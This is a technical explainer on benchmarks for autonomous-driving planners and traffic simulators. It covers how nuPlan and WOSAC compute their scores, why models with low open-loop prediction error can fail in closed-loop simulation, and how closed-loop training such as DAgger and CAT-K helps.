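For the 2023 nuPlan challenge, teams submitted their planner's code, because a closed-loop simulator has to query the planner at every step. The organisers ran it on the hidden test set in all three modes and ranked the entries by the plain mean:

$$\text{challenge score}=\frac{\mathrm{OLS}+\text{CLS-NR}+\text{CLS-R}}{3}$$

The winning entry, from Dauner and colleagues, had an OLS of 83 and scored 93 in both closed-loop modes, which gives 90.

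Open-loop accuracy thus counted for a third of the overall score, although Caesar and colleagues had argued in 2021 that distance-based open-loop metrics were unsuitable for judging long-term planning. This weighting affected the ranking of the two baselines that nuPlan's organisers entered. The IDM planner scored higher than Urban Driver, a learned planner, in both closed-loop modes (72 and 75 points against 68 and 70). But its OLS was 29 and Urban Driver's was 86, so the IDM planner finished with 59 points overall and Urban Driver with 75.

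The rule also rewarded teams for work on a part of the plan that the car never drives. OLS compares up to eight seconds of each plan with the log, but the controller uses only the first two. The winning team therefore used a rule-based planner for the first two seconds and had a neural network adjust the rest towards what a human would do, which raised its OLS without changing the driving. Dauner and colleagues themselves recommend limiting any such comparison with the human to a short horizon, such as the two seconds that affect the driving.

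## How does WOSAC score simulated traffic?

WOSAC scores simulated traffic on how closely it resembles real traffic. Safe or efficient driving improves the score only if it makes the traffic more realistic. The main score, the *realism meta-metric*, is a weighted mean of likelihoods. Each likelihood measures how probable the recorded drive is under the simulation.

### The task

An entrant receives the map, the traffic signals and about one second of recorded motion, and produces 32 joint futures for each scene. Each future lasts eight seconds and covers up to 128 road users, including the ego vehicle. At ten steps a second, that is up to 327,680 positions per scene. The 2023 test set had 44,520 scenes.

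Montali and colleagues simplified the task in two ways. Road users keep their initial size, and no new ones enter the scene. A pedestrian therefore can't step out from behind a parked van, a situation planners have to be careful about.

Entrants report positions and headings directly, and the rules don't require a realistic motion model. A simulated car may slide sideways, but its speeds and turning rates will then differ from those in the log, which lowers the score.

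Entrants also run the simulations themselves and upload only the results, whereas nuPlan's organisers ran each team's code. This is less work for everyone, but Waymo can't tell from a file of positions whether the simulation ran in closed loop. In 2023, Montali and colleagues read each team's report to find out. One high-scoring entry, MTR+++, replanned every two seconds instead of ten times a second. It also did not separate the ego vehicle's model from the traffic's, although the rules require this.

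### Realism as matching a distribution

Waymo calls a simulator realistic when each kind of future comes up as often in simulation as on the road. The simulator can produce any number of futures for a scene, but there is only one real future to compare them with. WOSAC therefore estimates a probability distribution from the simulated futures and measures how probable the real future is under it.

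It takes many scenes to test whether a model's probabilities are right. Suppose that in 70% of merges like the one on the ramp, the truck makes room. If the simulated truck always makes room, the simulation gives a probability of zero to what happened in the other 30% of scenes. If it makes room in 70% of rollouts, the simulation gives the real outcome a probability of 70% when the real truck makes room and 30% when it doesn't. No other model can get a higher average *logarithm* of the probability than this one, because the logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero.

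Montali and colleagues reduce each future to a few features, such as speed, and compute a likelihood for each one separately. They don't compute a single likelihood for the whole future because it consists of thousands of coordinates, and none of the 32 rollouts will match the log in all of them. Separate likelihoods also let entrants see which kind of error lowers their score.

### From rollouts to a score

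Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* describes the computation for a single feature, which works as follows for the speed of one road user.

1. The evaluator computes the road user's speed at each of the 80 steps in all 32 rollouts, and does the same for the log.
2. It pools the simulated speeds over time, which gives 32 × 80 = 2,560 values in no particular order.
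3. It sorts these values into the bins of a histogram and turns the counts into probabilities.
4. It looks up the probability of the bin that contains each logged speed.
5. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time and converts the result back into a likelihood between 0 and 1. Steps at which the log has no valid measurement don't count.

*ECoSim* (2026) explains that a scene's result for the feature is an average over the road users that the benchmark scores. Entrants have to simulate every road user, but the benchmark scores only some of them.

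In step 3, the evaluator adds a *pseudocount* of 0.1 to every bin, so that no bin has a probability of exactly zero. If a bin contains $n_b$ of the $n$ simulated values and there are $B$ bins, its probability is:

$$\hat p_b=\frac{n_b+0.1}{n+0.1\,B}$$

For a small example, take eight rollouts of four steps each, so that the pool has 32 speeds, and ten bins.

| Speed (m/s) | Simulated values | Probability |
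|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 12–14 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 14–16 | 3 | 0.094 |
| 16–18 | 6 | 0.185 |
| 18–20 | 8 | 0.245 |
| 20–22 | 7 | 0.215 |
| 22–24 | 4 | 0.124 |
| 24–26 | 2 | 0.064 |
| 26–28 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 28–30 | 0 | 0.003 |

The ten pseudocounts add up to 1, so the denominator is 33. A logged speed of 19 m/s is in the bin with 8 samples and gets a probability of 8.1/33, or about 0.245.

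Suppose the four logged speeds are 19, 19.5, 21 and 17.5 m/s. Their probabilities are 0.245, 0.245, 0.215 and 0.185, and averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives a likelihood of 0.22. If the last speed had been 29 m/s, which falls in an empty bin, the likelihood would have been 0.08, whereas a plain average of the four probabilities would have fallen only to 0.18. Averaging logarithms therefore penalizes a simulator more for leaving out something that a real driver did. With the full 2,560 simulated values, an empty bin's probability is about 0.00004.

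The evaluator then combines the features with fixed weights and averages over all scenes:

$$\text{realism}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}w_j\,m_{i,j}, \qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is the likelihood for feature $j$ in scene $i$, and $N$ is the number of scenes. (Montali and colleagues print an extra division by the number of features, which would keep every score below 0.12.)

This last average uses likelihoods rather than their logarithms, which weakens the link to distribution matching. Suppose the score depended only on whether the truck makes room. A simulation in which it always does so would average about 0.70 over many scenes. The faithful simulation, in which it does so 70% of the time, would average only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, although it is the better match. Averaging logarithms over scenes as well would give the faithful simulation the higher score.

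### The features

The 2023 version of the score had nine features. The current one has ten, because Waymo added traffic-light violations in 2025.

| Group | Feature | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Linear speed | Distance moved per step, forwards or backwards |
| | Linear acceleration | Change in speed between steps |
| | Angular speed | Change in heading between steps |
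| | Angular acceleration | Change in angular speed between steps |
| Interaction | Distance to nearest object | Gap in metres, negative if the two overlap |
| | Collision | Whether the road user hit anything |
| | Time to collision | Seconds until a vehicle would hit the one it is following, at constant speeds |
| Map | Distance to road edge | Metres to the edge, negative on the road |
| | Off-road | Whether the road user left the drivable area |
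| | Traffic-light violation | Whether a vehicle passed a red light |

Three of the features have yes-or-no values, so their histograms have only two bins. For collisions and road departures, the evaluator records one value per rollout, not one per step.

The kinematic group now has 20% of the total weight, the interaction group 45% and the map group 35%. Collisions and road departures make up half of the total between them. SMART-R1, the model introduced in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), has group scores of 0.494, 0.811 and 0.920, so its realism score is:

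$$0.20\times0.494+0.45\times0.811+0.35\times0.920=0.786$$

None of the features depends directly on where a road user was. A simulated car can take a different lane or exit without losing points if it moves, keeps its distance and stays on the road much as the recorded car did. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites this as an advantage over displacement errors and uses the realism score as its main measure of whether predicted scenes are plausible.

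### Why a perfect copy does not score 1

To find out how high scores can go, Montali and colleagues submitted 32 copies of the recorded future. This *logged oracle* had a minADE of zero, but its realism score in the 2023 paper was 0.722.

Even an exact copy of the logged motion can have a likelihood well below 1, because the evaluator pools values over time. Suppose a car accelerates steadily from 16 to 24 m/s in eight seconds, and each bin is 2 m/s wide. The car spends 20 steps in each of four bins. In 32 exact copies, a quarter of the pooled speeds fall into each bin, so every logged speed has a probability of about 0.25, and the likelihood is also about 0.25. If the car held a constant speed, all the values would fall into one bin and the likelihood would be almost 1.

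The oracle's likelihood for linear speed was only 0.561, which fits pooling speeds across steps. Waymo's description of the challenge reads as if the evaluator instead built a separate histogram for each step from the 32 speeds at that moment. With ten bins, a perfect copy would then have scored 32.1/33, or 0.97, at every step.

Montali and colleagues chose to treat time steps as independent because, with a separate histogram for each step, a simulation would have to reproduce the recorded behaviour at exactly the same moments. If the truck braked two seconds into the log but three seconds into every rollout, most of the logged speeds during braking would fall into empty bins. Pooling the time steps removes this dependence on timing, but it also makes the maximum score less than 1.

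Features with one value per rollout don't have this problem, and the oracle scored 1.000 on both collisions and road departures. It scored lowest on linear acceleration, at 0.330, because acceleration varies a lot within a drive.

Montali and colleagues call 0.722 a practical upper bound. The average log probability under a pooled histogram is highest when the simulated values have the same proportions as the logged ones, and a copy of the log has exactly those proportions. So no other rollouts can score higher on the same scenes, apart from a tiny effect of the pseudocount. The maximum differs between sets of scenes because it depends on how much the recorded road users varied their driving. Cornelisse computed an oracle score of 0.820 with the later weights, on a set of scenes without recorded collisions or road departures. Cornelisse also suggests dividing every score by the oracle's to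 make results easier to interpret.

### Baselines and the value of variety

The 2023 paper lists these results on the test set:

| Entry | Realism | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.155 | 50.71 |
| Constant velocity | 0.287 | 7.92 |
| Constant velocity with random noise | 0.324 | 7.24 |
| Wayformer, 32 identical rollouts | 0.338 | 6.82 |
| Wayformer, 32 diverse rollouts | 0.421 | 5.76 |
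| MVTE (2023 winner) | 0.645 | 1.67 |
| Logged oracle | 0.722 | 0.00 |

Wayformer is a forecasting model that Montali and colleagues turned into a sim agent. Both of its entries in the table replanned ten times a second. For the identical rollouts, each road user always followed the path with the highest predicted probability. For the diverse rollouts, the model drew each path at random according to its probability.

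Diversity raised the score from 0.338 to 0.421, or by about a quarter. (In their discussion, Montali and colleagues give the gain as 11%.) The diverse rollouts were no closer to the log on average, with an ADE of 6.87 metres compared with 6.82 for the identical ones. They scored higher because some of them can avoid a crash that appears in the most likely future but didn't happen. If all 32 rollouts are copies of that future, they all contain the crash, and the real outcome gets a probability close to zero. With diverse rollouts, the likelihood score for collisions rose from 0.449 to 0.635.

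Random variation in simulated motion can raise a WOSAC score even when the motion is unrealistic. Adding random noise to the constant-velocity baseline raised its score from 0.287 to 0.324. Its likelihood for linear speed rose from 0.074 to 0.157 because the noise spread the simulated speeds over more bins.

Even random positions score above zero. Their likelihood for time to collision was 0.734, only slightly below MVTE's 0.832. This is probably because most road users aren't closing in on a vehicle ahead at any given moment, so most values are the same in the log and in any simulation. It is therefore more useful to compare a score with those of the baselines and the oracle, since a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that a simulation is 60% realistic.

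### The current leaderboard

Waymo's leaderboard now uses the 2025 version of the metrics. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports the highest published score, 0.7865. The table combines the comparison in *AutoWorld* with two reference values from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026).

| Entry | Realism | Kinematic | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
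| Constant velocity | 0.3985 | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9183 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 |
| Logged oracle | 0.8330 | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 |

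The scores cannot be compared with those from 2023 because the features and weights have changed. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper for the oracle's score, so that score may come from a slightly earlier version of the metrics.

The top five models are within 0.0013 of each other, and the leader is about 0.047 below the oracle. AutoWorld is first overall but doesn't lead any of the three groups. SMART-R1 has the best kinematic score, DecompGAIL the best interaction score and TrajTok the best map score, so a modest change in the weights could change the ranking.

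The differences are probably small partly because several of these models are variants of SMART. SMART divides motion into short fragments and predicts the next fragment from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. CAT-K and SMART-R1 use the same design but change how the model is trained.

SMART-R1 was also trained on the benchmark's own score, with the realism meta-metric of its simulated scenes as the reward for reinforcement learning. In the paper's tests on a small validation set, this raised the score only from 0.7734 to 0.7740, and a further round of imitating human driving raised it to 0.7746. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods lowered the score, in the worst case to 0.7611.

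The choice of scenes affects the score more than the choice among the leading models. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the full test set, 0.011 more than on that validation set, and this difference is over eight times the spread of the top five scores. Cornelisse also found large differences between sets of scenes, and warns that the leading models may drive differently even though their scores are close.

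### One recorded future as the only reference

Cornelisse objects that WOSAC compares every simulation with a single recorded drive, although several ways of driving may be equally good. For example, if the recorded driver stopped for a pedestrian who was still some distance away when most drivers would have kept going, a simulation in which most cars keep going scores low on that scene.

The final score is an average over tens of thousands of scenes, so unusual drivers should matter less in it. The alternatives that Montali and colleagues discuss also have drawbacks. A collision rate needs no reference, but a simulation in which nobody moves can have a collision rate of zero. Other researchers compare simulated and real driving over a whole dataset. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, for example, do this on nuPlan with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one distribution would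 have to shift to become the other. In the WOSAC designers' experiments, measures of this kind were not very sensitive. They can also miss errors that cancel out, such as cars driving too fast on side streets and too slowly on main roads.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the logged driving used as the reference may be misleading. If a car ahead brakes for an obstacle hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors, the log contains a stop with no visible cause, and a model trained on such logs learns to stop for no reason. A score based on the log then favours models that do this.

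Wang and colleagues built CRAFT, which steers an existing model away from actions that look unreasonable given the whole simulated scene. Applying it to CAT-K reduced the collision rate from 4.7% to 3.9% and the rate of traffic violations from 3.5% to 2.3%, but it also lowered the realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. They attribute this to a trade-off between matching the log and behaving sensibly.

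Their own results suggest another cause. With CRAFT, the average distance from the log fell from 3.88 to 3.55 metres, but the distance of the closest rollout rose from 1.99 to 3.34 metres. The average and the minimum are now almost the same, so the 32 rollouts must have become much more alike. WOSAC's likelihoods penalise a lack of variety, which may account for much of the drop in score.

A higher realism score doesn't imply safer traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves with a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving. SMART scored highest on realism, at 0.755, but collided more often than the self-taught models. The self-taught model scored 0.68 without any human data and 0.725 with a small amount. This ranking may be the right one for someone who wants simulated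 traffic to behave like real traffic, including its mistakes.

### Ignoring when things happen

Pooling over time also discards the timing of a road user's actions. Suppose that in the log, the truck slows from 20 to 16 m/s as the ego vehicle merges, and then speeds up again. In a simulation, it holds its speed during the merge, then slows down and speeds up in the same way three seconds later, for no reason. The pooled speeds and accelerations are identical, so the speed and acceleration likelihoods are too. Only features that involve other road users, such as the distance to the nearest object, could reflect the truck's failure to make room.

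Cornelisse considers timing essential because drivers use it to coordinate, and recommends measuring behaviour such as yielding and the gaps that drivers accept. Montali and colleagues deliberately left timing out of the score so that a truck would not be penalised for braking a second later than the recorded one. A separate histogram for each time step would penalise that truck, but pooling the steps also avoids penalising a truck that brakes for no reason. Pooling over short windows of a second or two would be a compromise.

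Computing each feature separately causes a similar problem. A simulation may have the right speeds and gaps but combine them wrongly, with the fastest cars following most closely. Time to collision detects some of these errors because it depends on both speed and distance.

Cornelisse's last technical objection is that the evaluator doesn't smooth the histogram, so a tiny change in a logged value can move it into another bin and make its probability jump. In the example with ten bins, a logged speed of 17.9 m/s has a probability of 0.185 and one of 18.1 m/s has 0.245. Over 80 steps and thousands of scenes, most of these jumps should cancel out, and Cornelisse is unsure how much they affect the final scores.

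## Why can a model with low prediction error fail in simulation?

A low open-loop error means that a model predicts well from situations a human driver reached. In a closed-loop simulation, the model has to predict from situations it reached itself, and these may be unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. Displacement errors also don't measure how dangerous a mistake is, and they are computed from a recording in which nobody responds to the model.

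### Small errors add up

Suppose a model drives a car at 10 m/s on a straight road and turns it one degree too far left every 0.1 seconds. In an open-loop test of single steps, the evaluator puts the car back on the logged path before every query, so each prediction is off by 1 m × sin 1°, or 1.7 cm, however long the test lasts.

In closed loop, the car keeps the heading error it already has. It points 2 degrees off in the second step and 3 degrees off in the third, so it moves further sideways each time:

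$$\text{offset after } n \text{ steps}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sin(k^\circ)\ \text{m}\;\approx\;0.0175\times\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\ \text{m}$$

| Time | Heading error in closed loop | Error per step in open loop | Sideways offset in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1° | 1.7 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 0.5 s | 5° | 1.7 cm | 26 cm |
| 1 s | 10° | 1.7 cm | 96 cm |
| 2 s | 20° | 1.7 cm | 3.6 m |

After two seconds the car is about a lane away from where it should be. The offset grows roughly with the square of time because the heading error keeps growing.

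An error that always points the same way is an extreme case. If each one-degree error were equally likely to go left or right, the typical offset after two seconds would be about 0.9 metres. The offset would be even smaller, 0.66 metres, if the model still added a degree to the left at every step but first removed half of the existing heading error. The heading error would then level off at 2 degrees, and the offset would grow only in proportion to time. An open-loop test can't show whether a model makes such corrections, because the car starts every query without an error to correct.

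The example also assumes that the model's errors stay the same size. A model that learned from human driving has seen few cars that are a metre off-centre and pointing 10 degrees towards the kerb, so it will probably make larger errors there. *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting cycle, in which unfamiliar inputs lead to larger errors, which make the next inputs even less familiar.

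*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in models that drive from camera images by comparing their closed-loop driving with their results on NAVSIM. This benchmark takes a four-second plan made from one recorded moment and scores it on collisions, progress and comfort instead of displacement. In its first version, the model gets no feedback and the scenes don't react, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as open loop. Four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns but only 9–68% of turns in three closed-loop simulators, even though the simulators' rule for passing was more lenient. A better metric therefore doesn't solve the problem if the model is always tested from states that a human driver reached.

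Gao and colleagues checked whether the point two seconds ahead on each plan from one of these models, garage, lay within a 1-metre corridor around the human's path. At junctions, the point was outside the corridor in 2–3% of frames when garage planned from logged positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had driven to itself.

They then took ten turns that garage had failed and rotated each new plan by the car's current heading error, typically 0.7 degrees. Seven of the ten turns finished without incident. When they applied the same rotations in random directions, none did. Errors also build up on straight roads, but there the models usually steer back. They fail more often at junctions mainly because they don't make this correction. On one of the simulators, garage and three other models completed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns.

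### How fast errors can grow

The classical results on compounding errors come from *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road. Let $J(\pi)$ be the model's expected total cost and $J(\pi^{\ast})$ the expert's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this bound, from earlier work by two of them:

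$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{\ast})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

The square appears because the model could make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each. After that mistake, the model may be in states that the expert never visited. Its error rate there is unknown, so each of the remaining steps, up to $T$, could add 1 to the total loss.

The bound is better if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states that the model itself visits. It then also depends on $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

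$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{\ast})+uT\varepsilon$$

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with time. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

For an 80-step WOSAC rollout and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound allows 6.4 extra costly steps. With $u$ = 5, the second allows 0.4. Doubling the rollout length raises the first bound to 25.6 and the second to 0.8.

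To get a low error rate on the model's own states, Ross and colleagues introduced *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's drives.
2. Let the model drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and return to step 2.

They proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the models satisfies the linear bound, up to an added constant. The proof assumes a bounded, strongly convex training loss and unlimited data in each round. The error rate in this bound is the lowest that any single model can achieve over all the states collected, which may be higher than the lowest achievable on the expert's states alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives guarantees for a version of DAgger with logarithmic loss, the kind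 of loss used to train SMART and similar traffic models.

These bounds describe the worst case. Some artificial problems reach the quadratic bound, but driving may not. The formulas also can't take minADE as an input, because they depend on how often the model's action differs from the expert's. For steering, even a hundredth of a degree would count as a difference.

### Continuing the past

Cars usually keep moving as they were a moment ago. A model can therefore get a low displacement error by continuing the ego vehicle's recent speed and turning rate, while making little use of the road or the traffic. *LaWanle*, by Gao and colleagues, cites two earlier studies that found this on the nuScenes dataset. Dauner and colleagues examined the role of the ego vehicle's history on nuPlan.

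Suppose a human drives at 15 m/s for five seconds, then brakes at 3 m/s² for a red light and stops five seconds later. A model ignores the light and plans to keep the car's latest acceleration until the car stops. Once per second, an evaluator compares the model's plan for the next three seconds with the log.

| Plan made at | Error after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
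| 3 s | 0 | 0 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 4 s | 0 | 1.5 m | 6 m | 2.5 m |
| 5 s | 1.5 m | 6 m | 13.5 m | 7 m |
| 6–14 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average ADE over the fifteen plans is 0.67 metres, which looks good. From the sixth second on, the model predicts the stop perfectly because the human is already braking and the model continues the braking.

In closed loop, the past motion comes from the model's own driving. That motion contains no braking for the model to continue, so the car crosses the stop line at 15 m/s, two and a half seconds after the human began to slow down.

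The same extrapolation can also stop a car in the middle of the road, because a model that continues a slight slowing will eventually bring the car to a halt. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model. In closed loop, openpilot's plans decayed towards a stop, and in one simulator it completed only 22% of its routes on average. Extrapolation is one possible explanation, although openpilot's lack of a route input could also have contributed.

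### Which errors matter

Displacement error counts a metre the same in every direction. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 10 m/s in the middle of a lane 2.8 metres wide, with a kerb on the right. Placing the car 50 cm too far forward or 50 cm too far to the right adds the same 50 cm to the error, but the first means the car is a twentieth of a second early, while the second puts its wheels against the kerb.

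This also affects what a model learns. Over eight seconds, speed errors can add up to several metres, so a model trained to minimise distance error reduces its error more by slightly improving its speed predictions than by removing the last 50 cm of sideways error.

Some dangerous errors add little or nothing to displacement error. In another *LaWanle* experiment, Gao and colleagues chose turns that a model normally passes and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. This doesn't change the car's position, so the displacement error at that moment is zero. When they rotated the car towards the inside of the turn, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and their own model failed 5 of 27. Neither failed any when the rotation was towards the outside. A third model failed 14 of 44 turns when the car was rotated towards the outside and none when it was rotated towards the inside. Moving the car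 sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs.

Displacement errors also penalise safe alternatives, such as the merge behind the truck. A planner that copied the human's merge but ended up half a metre too close to the truck would have had a far lower error. Developers who use displacement error to choose between two versions of a model may therefore pick the one that copies the human's timing better but drives worse.

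This happened during the development of *Lao Siji*, a version of openpilot retrained for closed-loop driving. Gao and colleagues tried four variants that changed how closely the model followed the human log. None changed the overall score measurably, but each added between 3 and 18 scenes in which the car left the road or caused a collision. The variant with the most additional failures had trained for longer on logged drives and had the lowest open-loop displacement error of its group. Most of these variants had only one training run, so the result is only suggestive.

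Gao and colleagues explain that once the car diverges from the logged drive, the log is a poor guide because it describes a different position, at a different time, with the traffic in a different phase. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists other things that displacement errors often fail to measure, including progress along the route, obedience to traffic rules, and comfort.

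### Nobody reacts in open loop

The other drivers in a log responded to the human driver, and they don't react to the model's predictions. Their responses can even reveal what the human will do next. Suppose the truck in the merge scene slows down to let the human in. A second later in an open-loop test, the planner's input includes the open gap, from which it can predict the merge. In closed loop with reactive traffic, the gap may open only if the ego vehicle moves towards it, so a planner that waits for a gap before it moves could get stuck on the ramp.

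Yadav and Meisen warn that if the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths during training, a model may learn to wait for a gap that is certain to appear instead of negotiating for one.

A difference in timing can also cause a collision. *Lao Siji* drove in AlpaSim, a simulator in which the other road users repeated their logged movements. Gao and colleagues could compare its timing with the human's for 35 of the front collisions it caused. In 31 of these, the simulated car was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. A car that reaches a junction two seconds early may meet crossing traffic that had cleared the junction before the human arrived.

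In a WOSAC simulation, models control every road user, so each one's errors become inputs for the others, which never happens in a forecasting test. If one car drifts a metre to the left, the car beside it may brake or swerve, and the car behind that one has to respond too. How well they respond depends on the traffic model.

### The same network at two replan rates

In the WOSAC paper, Montali and colleagues directly tested how a forecasting network behaves when its predictions become its inputs. They took the Wayformer entry with 32 identical rollouts, whose network had been trained in open loop. They changed only the *replan rate*, the number of times per second the network received the updated scene and made new predictions.

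| | 2 Hz | 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.575 | 0.338 |
| ADE | 2.50 m | 6.82 m |
| Collision likelihood | 0.870 | 0.449 |
| Off-road likelihood | 0.866 | 0.305 |

When the network replanned at 10 Hz instead of 2 Hz, the realism score fell by 41%, almost to the level of the constant-velocity baseline, even though the network was responding to newer information. At 2 Hz, a simulated car follows one consistent path for half a second before the network plans again. Over eight seconds, the network uses its own output as input about 16 times at 2 Hz and about 80 times at 10 Hz. Montali and colleagues also tried intervals of up to 1.1 seconds, and the score declined smoothly as replanning became more frequent.

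The experiment can't separate the effects of compounding errors, extrapolation and interactions between road users, because all three change with the replan rate. But the network was the same at every replan rate, so its open-loop accuracy can't explain the difference.

Other teams in the 2023 challenge had the same trouble. Those that trained in open loop found they had to replan slowly to score well, and only the winning team trained its model in closed loop. But a car that replans every half second at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres between plans without responding to anything new.

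A model trained open-loop may perform best when it replans at an intermediate rate. On nuScenes, Yadav and Meisen measured a collision rate of 2.98% when such a model made a single plan for six seconds. The collision rate fell to 2.49% when the model replanned every two seconds, presumably because it had newer information, but rose to 3.95% when it replanned every half-second.

### What closed-loop training changes

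In closed-loop training, the model also learns from states that its own driving leads to. Yadav and Meisen run their model for two seconds during training, generate a new prediction from the state it has reached, and penalise that prediction's distance from the human's path. The model thus learns to return to the path after an error. They compared it with a model trained only on the log, using drone recordings of a busy intersection in Frankfurt. During the test, the other road users moved as they had in the log.

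| Time between plans | Collisions after open-loop training | Collisions after closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s (a single plan) | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 14.04% | 5.81% |

With a single plan, the two models are almost equally safe. With a new plan every half-second, closed-loop training prevents more than half of the collisions, but the collision rate is still over four times as high as with a single plan. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) reports a smaller effect on Argoverse 2 for QCNet, an existing forecasting model. Closed-loop training reduced QCNet's collisions by 17% at the highest replan rate and made little difference with a single plan.

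DAgger needs an expert to label every new state, which no human can do for millions of simulated states. The log is an easy substitute, but only while the simulated car does roughly what the human did. If the human turned left and the simulated car turned right, the human's path is useless as a target.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, solve this with CAT-K, a training method for models such as SMART that choose each motion fragment from a fixed list. Training repeats these steps:

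1. The model assigns a probability to every fragment.
2. Of the $K$ most probable fragments, the road user follows the one that brings it closest to its next logged position.
3. The training target is whichever fragment in the whole list would have brought it closest.
4. The next step starts from where the road user actually ended up.

With $K$ = 1, the road user always follows the model's first choice and may end up far from the log. If $K$ covers the whole list, the road user stays as close to the log as the fragments allow. Intermediate values expose the model to its own likely errors while keeping the log usable as a target. After this training, a version of SMART with 7 million parameters scored higher on WOSAC than one with 102 million. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model that plans for the ego vehicle, collisions fell by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9%.

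Lin and colleagues trained the same network open-loop and closed-loop and compared the realism of the traffic it simulated. For a model that chooses among 2,048 fragments, the realism score was 0.6666 after open-loop training and 0.7591 after closed-loop training. When the model could also adjust the chosen fragment, the scores were 0.7361 and 0.7674. These results come from only 150 scenes. The gap also depends on how well the open-loop version is tuned. When that version learned to predict four seconds ahead instead of half a second, it scored 0.7570.

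They also found that closed-loop training can make a model worse. To create training examples, they replaced the logged history with whichever of the model's own predictions best matched the log. When they chose the best match over four seconds, the history contained information about the future that the model had to predict. The model learned to use this information, which isn't available in a real simulation, and its score fell from 0.7570 to 0.7475. Choosing the best match over the next half-second removed the problem.

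Training on the model's own errors seems to matter. For *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues retrained openpilot, which was not designed to turn at junctions. It passed 19% of turns in AlpaSim at first, 51% after training on logs and 76% after closed-loop training. They then pushed the car off its line and taught the model to return. The model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version that had trained equally long without them, but it was no better at turns without a push. Artificial errors can still help. In *Lao Siji*, removing training examples with a shifted or rotated car lowered the AlpaSim score by 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1.

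Closed-loop training also improves only the skills it trains. *Lao Siji* learned to correct its steering but not to brake. Its score rose from about 0.77 to 0.91, but it still caused a front collision in about 15 of 433 scenes.

### When a low open-loop error is enough

Low open-loop error is enough when a model's output never becomes its input. A forecaster that predicts the truck's path for a planner receives new measurements of the truck every cycle, so its errors can't accumulate this way. The same is true of a single short plan, as the first row of the Frankfurt comparison suggests.

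In closed loop, a model that copied the human exactly would stay on the recorded trajectory if the other road users also moved as recorded. For an imperfect model, the quadratic bound guarantees little unless the error rate is very low. To guarantee an expected extra cost below a tenth of a step over 80 steps, the model would have to choose a different action from the expert less than once in 64,000 steps on average.

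With the linear bound and $u$ = 5, an error rate of one difference in 4,000 steps would be low enough. But the rate must hold on the states that the model itself reaches, and finding those states requires running the model in closed loop.

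## How closely do open-loop and closed-loop scores agree in experiments?

A low open-loop error doesn't guarantee good driving, but it could still be a useful guide if models with lower errors usually drive better. Researchers test this by scoring the same models both ways and comparing the rankings. A common measure is *Spearman's rank correlation*:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

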